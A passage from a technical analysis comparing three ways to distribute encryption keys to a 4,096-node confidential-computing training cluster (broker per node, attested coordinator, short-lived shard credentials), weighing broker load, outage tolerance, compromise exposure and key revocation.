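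Nobody enforces conditions on the group, such as a limit of 4,096 nodes, unless the broker keeps a record of its earlier releases.

### One attested coordinator

Microsoft's throttling guidance suggests a different pattern for nodes that need the same secret: one program reads it from Key Vault and passes it to all the others, which keep it only in memory. To do this safely, the program has to run in a TEE and check the nodes itself:

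1. A coordinator in a confidential VM passes attestation at the broker and receives the three keys. The release policy accepts only the coordinator's measurement, so no node can go around it.
2. Each node sends the coordinator its evidence and its public key.
3. The coordinator checks the evidence and marks the node on a list of the job's members.
4. When all 4,096 nodes have passed, the coordinator encrypts the three keys for each node and sends them.
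5. If a node fails, its replacement asks the coordinator, which removes the old node from the list and admits the new one.

The broker now handles three requests instead of 12,288. The work of checking evidence moves to the coordinator, which has to verify 4,096 nodes.

The coordinator helps most when the broker is down, because it already has the keys in memory and can give them to replacement nodes. Those nodes have to wait only if the coordinator fails too. If it fails as often as the servers in the 32,000-GPU job, it has about a 0.03% chance of failing during a three-hour outage, compared with a 69% chance that at least one training node fails. The coordinator must also be able to check attestation evidence without the broker. If it sends the evidence to an outside verifier, an outage there would still block replacements.

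The coordinator is a single point of failure, though the broker can supply a new one. The replacement would not have the membership list unless the old coordinator had saved an encrypted copy and protected it against rollback. A standby in another building would help with both problems, but it would be one more machine holding all the keys.

The chance that a shared key leaks hardly changes, since 4,097 machines now hold the keys instead of 4,096. But a compromised coordinator is worse than a compromised node because it can also admit machines the attacker chooses. The broker's log would contain only the coordinator's three requests, so the company should have the coordinator send its own log elsewhere.

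### Short-lived credentials and separate shards

In the third arrangement, the broker decides which shards each node may read, and a separate key store releases only those keys:

1. The node passes attestation, and the broker finds it on the list of members.
2. The broker signs a credential that names the node's public key, one checkpoint shard and the next data shard. It expires after an hour.
3. The node presents the credential to the key store, which encrypts the two shard keys under the node's public key.
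4. Nodes show each other their credentials and agree on traffic keys in pairs, so the cluster needs no shared traffic key.
5. Every 30 minutes, the node attests again and gets a new credential, with the next data shard when it is due.

Startup requires 4,096 credentials and 8,192 shard keys, again a total of 12,288 requests. If each node reads a new data shard every hour, renewals and new keys add about 3.4 requests per second, far below the limits of either cloud service.

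An attacker who compromises a node gets one checkpoint shard, one data shard, that node's own connections and whatever passes through its memory. If the job reads its dataset once over 60 days, one node receives about one part in 5.9 million of the data each hour. An intruder who stays hidden keeps receiving new shards, so early detection reduces the loss. It hardly does so when the nodes share a key.

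This arrangement is the most vulnerable to outages. If credentials last an hour and are renewed every 30 minutes, a node's credential may have as little as 30 minutes left when an outage begins. Once it expires, the node cannot fetch new data keys and stops when it finishes its current shard. A three-hour outage would therefore always stop the job, whereas with a shared key it has a 31% chance of not affecting the job.

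Nodes could fetch data keys and credentials for the next four hours and renew them hourly, which would cover a three-hour outage. A compromised node would then expose four hours of data instead of one, still only about one part in 1.5 million. Replacement nodes would still have to wait for the broker unless spares already had credentials for the shards they took over.

### The arrangements compared

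| | Every node asks the broker | Attested coordinator | Short-lived credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests at start | 12,288 to the broker | 3 to the broker, 4,096 to the coordinator | 12,288 to the broker and key store |
| What one compromised node exposes | Everything under the three shared keys | The same | Its own shards and connections, and data in its memory |
| Three-hour broker outage | Replacements wait | Replacements get keys from the coordinator | All nodes stop when their keys or credentials run out |
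| Who enforces group conditions | Nobody, unless the broker keeps a record | The coordinator | The broker, through its list of members |

A company could combine the coordinator with separate shard keys. The coordinator would hold all the keys and give each node only its own, so a broker outage would not interrupt the supply and a compromised node would expose little. This concentrates the risk in the coordinator, but one small machine that runs little software is easier to guard than 4,096 nodes with a full training stack. For this cluster, the combination therefore looks better than any of the three arrangements alone.

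### Why a broker cannot take a key back

Once a node has a key, it can decrypt data without the broker's permission. Suppose that after the broker releases the checkpoint key to node 17, an intruder copies it to a computer elsewhere. The company then discovers the intrusion and tells the broker to refuse node 17. The copied key still opens every checkpoint the job has encrypted with it, even if the company also shuts down the node.

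The company can still protect later checkpoints from the intruder by creating a new checkpoint key and releasing it to the other 4,095 nodes, which would take about 20 seconds with one vault and 2,048-bit keys. This works provided that no other node is compromised and that node 17 can no longer receive weights from its peers.

Older checkpoints can now be protected only by keeping the intruder away from the encrypted files. The company should cut off access to the storage, then delete the old checkpoints or re-encrypt them with new data keys. Wrapping the old data keys under a new master key is not enough, because an intruder who had already unwrapped them could still read the files. These steps do not protect files the intruder copied before 11 a.m.

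A shared dataset key is slower to replace because the company has to re-encrypt the whole dataset. At 100 gigabytes per second, 500 terabytes would take about 83 minutes. With separate data keys, the company would have to re-encrypt only the shards whose keys node 17 had received.
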